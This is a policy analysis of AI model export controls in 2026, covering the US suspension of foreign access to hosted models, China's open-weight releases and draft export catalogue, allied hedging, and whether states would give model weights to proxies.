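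Foreign access also shrank over the summer and did not fully recover. Before 12 June, organisations in more than 15 countries could use Anthropic's strongest model, but in September only American organisations could. The jailbreak cannot explain this change, because it was a problem with Fable 5's guardrails. By the autumn, releasing new models to Americans first had become normal.

Critics of the June order thought it would do the United States more harm than good. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home and investors to doubt whether American AI companies were safe investments. Others blamed Anthropic, including Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that a company that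 describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Allied governments had seen how quickly the service could stop, and they began to prepare for losing it. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were publishing model weights, which the United States could not switch off with a letter.

Both restrictions ended within about three weeks of becoming public. The Commerce Department blocked two models on a Friday evening without consulting other departments, found that it had also cut off American companies, and restored the service by the end of the month. Officials who decide this quickly have a particular reason to prefer hosted access, because it is the form of sharing they can undo. No one has reported the American government giving another state the weights of a closed frontier model or refusing a request for them.

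## Why has China let its models be downloaded, and why is it now adding controls?

In the summer of 2026, while the US government was deciding which foreigners could use hosted American models, Chinese companies published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Observers had expected the Chinese government to stop such releases ever since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the country's strongest models, but the draft would let companies keep publishing weights after little more than a filing.

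### What a trailing country gives up

China has had little exclusivity to lose by publishing weights, because its models mostly trail the best American ones. Kimi K3 offered most foreign customers a lower price and a copy they could run and alter themselves. Customers whom American companies turn away, such as those in Russia, gained more from it.

The leader bears most of the commercial damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American laboratory earns 10 billion dollars a year from its models and spends 5 billion on computing to serve customers. If free Chinese weights force it to cut prices by 20 percent and it sells no more than before, its revenue falls to 8 billion while its computing bill stays the same. That leaves 3 billion instead of 5 billion for salaries and the next training run, a drop of 40 percent. Lower prices would bring in some new customers, so the loss would be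 smaller.

Chinese developers also cut their own prices. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that they were still competing aggressively on price even as their models grew much larger. (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.) Once a company has published its weights, it can hardly raise its price, because any hosting company can sell the same model for little more than the cost of the chips.

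Publishing model weights also attracts users who are slow to leave, because a firm that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own records would have to repeat much of that work to switch. The supplier gains influence over how people build with AI without signing contracts with them.

### Why the companies publish

Besides these advantages to China as a country, companies have their own reasons to release their models openly. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, an analysis of Chinese policy, Graham Webster (2026) writes that Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received that an open release helps them attract investors and staff. He also points out that a company with few advanced chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model.

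The chip shortage makes non-rivalry more valuable to a Chinese developer than to an American one. For example, a company with 20,000 chips that needs 15,000 for training would have 5,000 left, enough to run about 8,300 agents at the earlier ratio of 0.6 chips per agent. If customers wanted 100,000 agents, the company would need 55,000 more chips, which American export controls make hard to buy. If it published the weights, its customers and hosting companies abroad would have to find the chips instead. It would lose most of the revenue from those users, whom it could not have served anyway.

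The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), says China's AI industry has weak profitability because publishing open models relies largely on revenue that companies hope to earn later. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which looks like an attempt to collect some of that revenue sooner.

Webster lists benefits to the Chinese state beyond company revenue. Chinese technology becomes part of workflows around the world, and people who use it may think better of China. Some may also buy Chinese cloud services. He adds that if leaders in Beijing want to retaliate against American chip controls, cheap open models give them a way to do so, because they challenge the high prices American AI companies depend on.

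Xi Jinping, China's leader, seemed to endorse open release in a July 2026 speech, saying that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks many people read too much into that line. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. On this reading, the government had allowed open release without committing to it.

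### How widely foreigners use the models

*Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, ranks openness close to performance among the things developers consider when choosing a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, attributes about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 to models from Chinese developers, slightly more than the share for American companies. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model a thousand times for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million people. The count also predates newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

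By late 2026 American companies had become conspicuous users of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which the news site The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were choosing the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

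The warning about removal concerns a real dependence, but a milder one than dependence on a hosted service. If Beijing stopped exports tomorrow, an American company could keep running the Chinese weights it already had. It would lose access only to later models, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 lost all access within hours in June 2026. The risk that the weights themselves are harmful, for example because the model writes code with hidden weaknesses, exists whether or not China ever withholds anything.

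### Is it a way of weakening the United States?

Kroenig found that states too weak to be harmed by a new nuclear power sometimes helped create one to constrain a stronger rival. China's position in AI looks similar. It trails the United States, it does not rely on American protection, and each model it releases erodes an advantage that Washington has tried for years to preserve with chip controls.

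France chose to help Israel because the two had a common enemy. The comparison fails because a company that publishes its weights helps anyone who uses them, including American firms. When DoorDash pays less for AI, the American economy gains a little even though OpenAI or Anthropic loses a customer. A government that wanted to constrain American power through AI would do better to help Iran or Russia and leave American businesses to pay full price.

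The pattern of releases also looks commercial. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all publish some models and keep others closed. This fits a business that publishes what brings in users and charges for the rest better than it fits a campaign against American laboratories, which would have had them publish everything. As Webster remarks, R1's success probably surprised many Chinese officials too, so they are unlikely to have planned it.

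Chinese companies therefore probably released their weights for commercial reasons, and rivalry helps to explain why officials let them. We would have better evidence if the two motives conflicted. If Chinese companies obtained enough chips and customers to make closed models more profitable, they would presumably stop publishing weights. The government would then have to pay or order them to continue if it valued the harm to American companies for its own sake. BOFIT's doubts about profits suggest that the government may face this choice soon.

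### The talks of summer 2026

The government's own doubts became public on 8 July, when Reuters reported that officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the state planning agency attended along with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Reuters' sources, the talks covered both closed and open models, and officials raised the idea of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

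Beijing had already been trying to keep other parts of the AI industry in China. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and it was investigating whether Manus and other companies that had moved abroad had broken export laws. The same Reuters story links to a report that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI researchers at private firms. China was letting model weights leave the country while trying to keep the people who could build the next models, much as the United States sold the F-35 but kept its source code.

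Two of the sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, which could find flaws in Chinese software and which Washington might use against China. Restricting Chinese models does nothing to stop an American one, so the restrictions make more sense as a response to worry about what Chinese companies would publish next. If a Chinese model with the skills of Mythos were posted for anyone to download, it could be used to attack Chinese hospitals and power stations too. In the supplier's inequality, the possible harm L was growing for China as its models improved.

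In the same week, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the frontier. The research firm Trivium China thought that officials were trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks and the state's ability to control them. Two weeks later, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. Officials did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, the largest release of the year, five days after that.

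A group of legal experts had already proposed a stricter system at a round table in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced models would face a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off the internet or restrict them to users in China.

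### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, known in English as Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. According to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy documents, a prohibited technology may not leave China under any circumstances, while a restricted one may leave on conditions set out in other laws.

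China's catalogue already contained technologies in which China leads. The July 2025 revision added several for making lithium-ion batteries, an industry that Chinese companies dominate, as they do solar manufacturing. AI is different because China is still behind. In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts justify the additions by saying that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports it too, and must keep core technologies from leaving the country.

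Banned AI technologies would include software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the core technology of large models trained on "core data", the legal category for data that matters most to national security. A model can reproduce parts of what it was trained on, so publishing its weights may also publish some of the data. Using AI to help find software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned.

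The limits for large models come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to a summary of the post in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a model falls under the controls if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The Chinese business magazine Caixin also gives the 2 trillion parameter figure in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

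The first of these limits is the same as in the Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule, but it would catch few Chinese models at present. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of the amount it sets. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the parameter limit. GLM-5.3 has only about a third of the parameters that limit allows, although it is better at hacking by some measures of the two families' skills. Officials can easily check a model's size, but size is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

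The ranking is the most interesting limit because it tightens automatically as China catches up. It covers only the ten best models, so a country with none of them has nothing to control under it. If Chinese companies enter the top ten, their models become controlled, and the limit stops applying to a model once ten better ones exist. The limit in effect codifies the prediction that a state guards its models more closely as its lead grows. Companies will argue about which test decides the ranking, since Chinese models have done much better on general indexes than on hacking tests.

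### Lending the use and giving the copy

A ministry spokesperson gave the clearest account of how the controls would work in an interview that ifeng published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said that a way of taking a model abroad counts as an export if it moves restricted technology from inside China to outside. The table applies this test to a model on the restricted list.

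| How a foreigner gets the model | Where the weights end up | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| website, app, or software that queries it | with the Chinese company | outside the controls |
| light version on the user's own device | the light version, with the user | outside the controls |
| the company's own cloud abroad | abroad, but with the company | licence, which can be automatic |
| the customer's own servers abroad | with the customer | licence, with ordinary review |
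| new open release | with everyone | licence, which can be automatic |
| weights already public | with everyone | exempt |

The draft does not restrict foreign customers from sending questions to a model on a Chinese server and receiving its answers. The ministry said that products made with a listed technology are generally outside the controls, and answers seem to count as products. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. China has less reason than the US to fear foreigners training their own models on its models' answers, because they can buy better answers from American models. China may also have a diplomatic reason to leave answers uncontrolled. The US Treasury Secretary had floated sanctions over Chinese distillation of American models, and a Chinese rule that treated answers as exported technology would have strengthened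 the case for them.

Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, because the customer then has a copy. If the servers abroad belong to the Chinese company, the ministry regards the risk as relatively controllable and offers an automatic licence. The company can still delete the weights and close accounts, unless the host government seizes the machines.

The draft doesn't strictly separate use from copies, because it allows light versions, and a small model on a user's laptop is as much a copy as a large one in a data centre. The drafters probably allowed them because a model cut down to fit a laptop has lost much of what made the original worth controlling.

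Open release fits the distinction worst. It gives up more than any private sale could, yet companies that publish weights would get automatic licences, a process the spokesperson described as close to "report it and it goes". A company that gave the same weights to one hospital in Brazil would face a review. Judged only by how far the weights can spread, open release should face the stricter check.

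The ministry's stated reason is to support open-source innovation. The order also makes more sense if companies publish different models from the ones they supply privately. A company publishes models it is willing to give away, but it may offer a large foreign customer a private copy of a model it keeps closed. Reviewing private copies would then protect the models that companies consider most valuable. However, a company could avoid a slow review by publishing the model, which would let anyone download it, including the customer.

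The American chip rule of 19 November gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights. It restricts the overseas clouds that the Chinese draft favours, and a company that can't get chips for its own foreign data centres can still publish its weights for others to run.

The ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for building skills, sharing technology and writing rules together. China proposed the organisation in 2025, and the ministry mentioned it alongside its support for AI in developing countries. The ministry did not specify in the interview what kind of licence members would get. The promise resembles the tiers of the Diffusion Rule, but Washington sorted countries mainly by how well they controlled onward transfer, while Beijing would favour those that joined its organisation.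 In the supplier's inequality, the American tiers were designed to lower q, and the Chinese promise seems meant to raise A.

### How much has changed for open release?

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the outflow of models but was not doing so. The draft supports this reading, because the ministry would learn of each release in advance even if licences were automatic, and it could move open releases to ordinary review by changing the conditions. The ministry loses no control by exempting weights that are already public, since no licence could bring them back.

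The ban on AI that writes malicious code could matter more for open models than the licences do. Companies can get an automatic licence only for restricted technologies, and they can't get any licence for prohibited ones. GLM-5.3 is a general model that turned Mozilla's security fixes into working attacks. The ministry's explanation leaves open whether such a model would count as technology for generating malicious code or only as a general model that is good at programming. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites the ministry's concern about systems that can autonomously generate and modify malicious software, and the strongest open-weight models are getting close to that description. If officials read the ban broadly, it could stop the open release of the next generation of Chinese models even while the favourable terms for open source remained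 in force.

Part of the system took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting a listed technology. The requirement also covers exports they have already begun. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. The information they must provide includes the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. These questions suit a private sale better than a file that anyone can download for free.

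On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan notes that neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Announcement No. 48 tells companies to register but does not describe registration as permission, so either the account was writing loosely or the ministry is treating registration as an application for permission. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that little changed in practice for DeepSeek because people outside China were already using its models.

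Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement. Like K3, the model was well over the proposed parameter limit. Because it was new, the exemption for public technology did not yet apply, and Moonshot would presumably have had to register it. Its release is better evidence of the government's tolerance than the post about DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. They asked for views on the list, the technical limits and the easier licensing terms, so the parts that protect open release could also be revised. The final catalogue's limits can apply only to later models, because anyone could already download K3.1 Pro.

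## Why would an ally want its own copy, and would a state give one to a proxy?

A hosted American model is probably better than any model an ally can download, but the ally can use it only as long as the company and Washington allow.

### Influence after delivery

Arms suppliers keep some influence after a sale because buyers need spare parts, ammunition and training, but this influence works slowly. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iranian mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and the air force kept flying F-14s throughout the war with Iraq in the 1980s, though the number able to fly gradually fell.

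A hosted model can stop in one evening, as Fable 5 did, or the supplier can change it while it keeps running. An essay in Chicago Policy Review points out that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, but Washington and the provider can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it. An ally might not notice a small change, such as weaker answers on one subject, unless its staff regularly gave the model the same test questions and compared the answers.

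To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to an ally and the best open-weight model is worth 80. The supplier cuts the ally off for a year, and the ally needs three months to move its work to the open-weight model. It loses 25 during the move and 15 over the other nine months, or 40 in total. An ally that already keeps the open-weight model running as a spare loses only 20. An ally with its own copy of the American weights loses almost nothing at first, though it misses later versions.

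The ally stands to lose the 40 if the supplier cuts it off, and that is also roughly the most the supplier could extract by threatening to do so. The form of sharing that suits the supplier best is therefore the one the ally trusts least. Anything that protects the ally from a cut-off, such as a spare model or its own copy, reduces the supplier's influence by the same amount.

On this scale, an ally without a spare lost at most about 5 in the 18-day cut-off in June 2026, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Governments had more reason to fear a longer cut-off. In June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost the service too, which gave Washington a reason to restore it quickly. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can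 now separate foreigners from Americans, another order could last much longer without affecting American customers.

### What allied governments decided

Allies were worried before the order. On 1 June, *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) described a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could use an AI "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement. It recommended that Washington plan for emergencies with its allies and better assure them of continued service. Some of what governments announced after 12 June was therefore already under way.

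| Date in 2026 | Government | Decision | Reported connection with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Japan | 387.3 billion yen for a domestic model that controls robots | none |
| 7 July | European Union | a cybersecurity plan, mostly recommendations | press reports link the two |
| 16 July | South Korea | a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year | press reports link the two |
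| 2 October | South Korea | 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model | officials cited Mythos Preview in April instead |

Japan's funding is the weakest evidence of a reaction. The industry ministry announced it on the day Washington lifted the controls (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that it is the first part of a five-year commitment of up to 1 trillion yen, about 6.2 billion dollars, to a consortium led by SoftBank, and that the aim is to rely less on American and Chinese AI. But no ministry puts together a programme like that in 18 days, and a model that controls robots would not replace Mythos in defending a power grid.

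Japan did react in other ways. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked Washington to explain the suspension within days (ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026)). Tokyo has also been setting up regular talks on AI with India, France and other countries, partly to find foreign customers for Japanese companies. South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) gives the American restrictions as one reason for the talks, but the arrangement with India began in April.

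The European Commission said on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026)). In practice, though, the EU responded to losing hosted access mainly by negotiating for it. Its July plan relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model by 10 September (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)), but two weeks later only American organisations could use the company's newest one, Mythos 5.1.

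South Korea came closest to doing the opposite. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July that the government would train existing Korean models on security data and have a cybersecurity model within the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents this as a result of the American clampdown. The larger October plan is harder to attribute to the clampdown. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that officials and companies said their thinking changed in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. They were reacting to what the model could do, two months before anyone lost access to it. The government's older national model project dates from June 2025 and was already in difficulty.

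The October money would buy 3.9 trillion won's worth of computing, including 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won's worth of training data. Seoul's goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which South Korea can already download for free. At the earlier ratio of 0.6 chips per agent, 10,000 chips would run Kimi K3 for more than 16,000 agents at once, so a government that only wanted a copy could use that model without training a new one. Seoul apparently also wants people who can make the next model, since a copy becomes outdated and its owner can't rely on Beijing to publish a successor. It may also distrust code written by a Chinese model.

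South Korea would still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for chips. This is closer to an air force's dependence on spare parts, because chips that Nvidia has already delivered will keep working for years.

No Gulf government seems to have announced a decision in response to the cut-off. The United Arab Emirates had less need to respond because it has funded its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, since 2023. Its recent dealings with Washington have mostly been about chips.

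Officials and executives have discussed this more than governments have acted on it. In August, South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam (2026), *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). In October, Mistral's Arthur Mensch said Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin (2026), *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Mensch sells a European alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this warning. Companies also acted faster than governments. Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched rivals to Anthropic's Mythos before the export ban ended (Constantin (2026), *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*).

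None of the four decisions in the table would give a government its own copy of a closed American model. Allied officials may have assumed that Washington would refuse. Or they may not have thought to ask, since companies rather than governments own the weights.

### Guarantees for allies

The essay in Chicago Policy Review proposes agreeing on an allied-access framework before the next emergency. The framework would set the criteria for how capable a model each ally gets, the conditions under which Washington may restrict access, and the protections allies have against abrupt withdrawal. It would treat hosted access separately from transfers of weights. In return, allies with access to the better models would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the service and limit onward transfer. For hosted access, limiting onward transfer would mean not lending accounts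 to outsiders and not letting anyone collect the model's answers for distillation.

Advance notice of a cut-off is probably the most useful thing an ally could ask for. In the example above, three months' warning would let the ally move its work while the service still ran, halving its loss from 40 to 20. Keeping a spare model ready would reduce the loss by the same amount. If the spare costs 5 a year and the supplier gives no notice, it is worth having when the ally puts the chance of a cut-off above 25 percent a year. With notice, the spare saves nothing, so the ally has no reason to pay for it.

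The June order would have counted as an emergency under almost any framework. Officials feared a jailbreak and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. An American government would not give up the right to issue such an order, but it could agree in advance on a list of foreign users who would keep their access, such as an ally's cyber agency and its electricity companies. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did this for American organisations, though two weeks after the cut-off. The G7's talks about "trusted partners" suggested a similar approach.

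Allies would also have to believe the guarantee. The Commerce Department published the Diffusion Rule, which favoured 18 of them, and stopped enforcing it four months later. A later administration could drop an access agreement the same way. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that their main products will remain at risk of sudden suspension until Congress acts. A law would reassure allies more than a letter from a minister, though Congress could later change it.

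Buyers of commercial software can get a stronger guarantee, called escrow. The seller leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who hands it to the customer if the seller stops supporting the product. A supplier could do the same with weights. The ally would get its copy if the service ended without notice, but that might happen when relations were at their worst and the supplier least wanted the ally to have it. The agent's copy would also be another target for thieves. An American government worried about whether it could recall weights would be unlikely to agree to this.

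A few allies have leverage that protects them better than a written promise. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes them. Washington would think carefully before cutting off either country. But the essay notes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to build a replacement at home.

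### Does revocable access teach allies to hedge?

The main objection to relying on hosted access is that each cut-off makes customers look for alternatives. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called the June order "an effective advertisement" for countries to develop their own AI. The essay in Chicago Policy Review accepts much of this objection and concludes that American influence will last only while American models are clearly better and the terms are credible enough for allies to stay.

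On this view, hedging is hard for Europe. It has wealth and good researchers, but it lacks an integrated capital market, cheap energy and cloud companies as large as America's, and it would have to pay for each new generation of models. Turning to China, on the same view, would replace one dependence with a deeper one.

That argument is convincing for building frontier models and for Chinese cloud services, but less so for downloaded weights, which no foreign government can switch off. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so an ally can cheaply keep one on its own servers as a backup while using the American service every day. I expect careful governments to do this whatever Washington promises, because a backup also protects them against ordinary failures, such as a cable fault or a bankrupt provider.

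 A framework would then mostly affect how much of their daily work allies entrust to American models.

Hedging reduces the influence Washington could gain from a threat, but an ally that can still defend its hospitals during a trade dispute is more useful in a war. In the supplier's inequality, a partner's spare model leaves most of A intact. Hedging is therefore much less of a concern for a government that shares AI to strengthen its partners than for one that shares it to keep them obedient.

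### Weights for an armed proxy

An armed proxy is a group, such as a militia or a rebel army, that a state arms or pays to fight for its purposes. There is no widely known documented case of a state giving a proxy the weights of a general-purpose model, though a secret transfer would leave little trace. States may already have given proxies narrower models, because drones with automatic target recognition each contain a small one.

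Weights seem easy to give to a proxy, because the sponsor keeps its own copy and uses up no stock. Inspectors who check on exported weapons rely on serial numbers, storage sites and visits, as the R Street Institute explains in its criticism of the June order, and a file needs none of these. A courier can carry it on a portable drive. The sponsor can also deny supplying the weights, because a file has no factory markings.

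A sponsor can credibly deny supplying a model only if the proxy could have got it without help. If soldiers capture a militia's computer with GLM-5.3 on it, they learn nothing about the sponsor from the model, since anyone can download it. If they find a closed model, they can identify it by comparing its answers with those of the hosted version, and very few governments could have supplied it.

The sponsor also can't take the weights back. In the 1990s the CIA tried to buy back Stinger missiles it had given Afghan fighters in the 1980s, and each one it recovered was one fewer in circulation. Buying back a weights file wouldn't have that effect, because the proxy could keep a copy. Proxies change sides, split and lose bases to their enemies, and a model that helps a militia break into one country's power company would work about as well against the sponsor's.

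In the earlier calculation, sharing with allies that each had a 3 percent yearly risk of a leak broke even at a lead of about eight months. If a proxy is worth as much as one of those allies but has a 50 percent chance of losing the file in a year, which seems fair for a group that moves between safe houses, sharing breaks even at a lead of about ten days. If the proxy is worth ten times as much, because it is fighting a war that the sponsor cares about, the break-even lead rises to about three and a half months. In most cases the sponsor would do better to wait until the proxy could download an equally good model for free.

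Few proxies could use a large model fully, because most could run only about as many agents as the small group in the earlier table. A proxy could rent chips, but it would have to trust the company that owns them. Smaller models run on ordinary computers and are already free.

A sponsor with a strong model can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model at home and sharing its output. For example, the sponsor's intelligence service could use the model to write an attack on a particular company's software and give the proxy only the finished program. The program stops working once the company fixes the flaw it exploits. The proxy then has to come back for the next one, so the sponsor keeps the kind of influence that a weapons supplier gets from ammunition.

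The states that depend most on proxies are poorly placed to give them models. Iran has supplied weapons to groups across the Middle East for decades, but it has no frontier model, so it could pass on little that its partners can't download. The United States and China have the best models and the most to lose from a leak. For most sponsors' proxies, chips and an engineer who can connect the model to their operations are scarcer than the model itself. A sponsor can share weights and still keep them, but it loses the use of any chips or engineer it sends, though it can call the engineer home.
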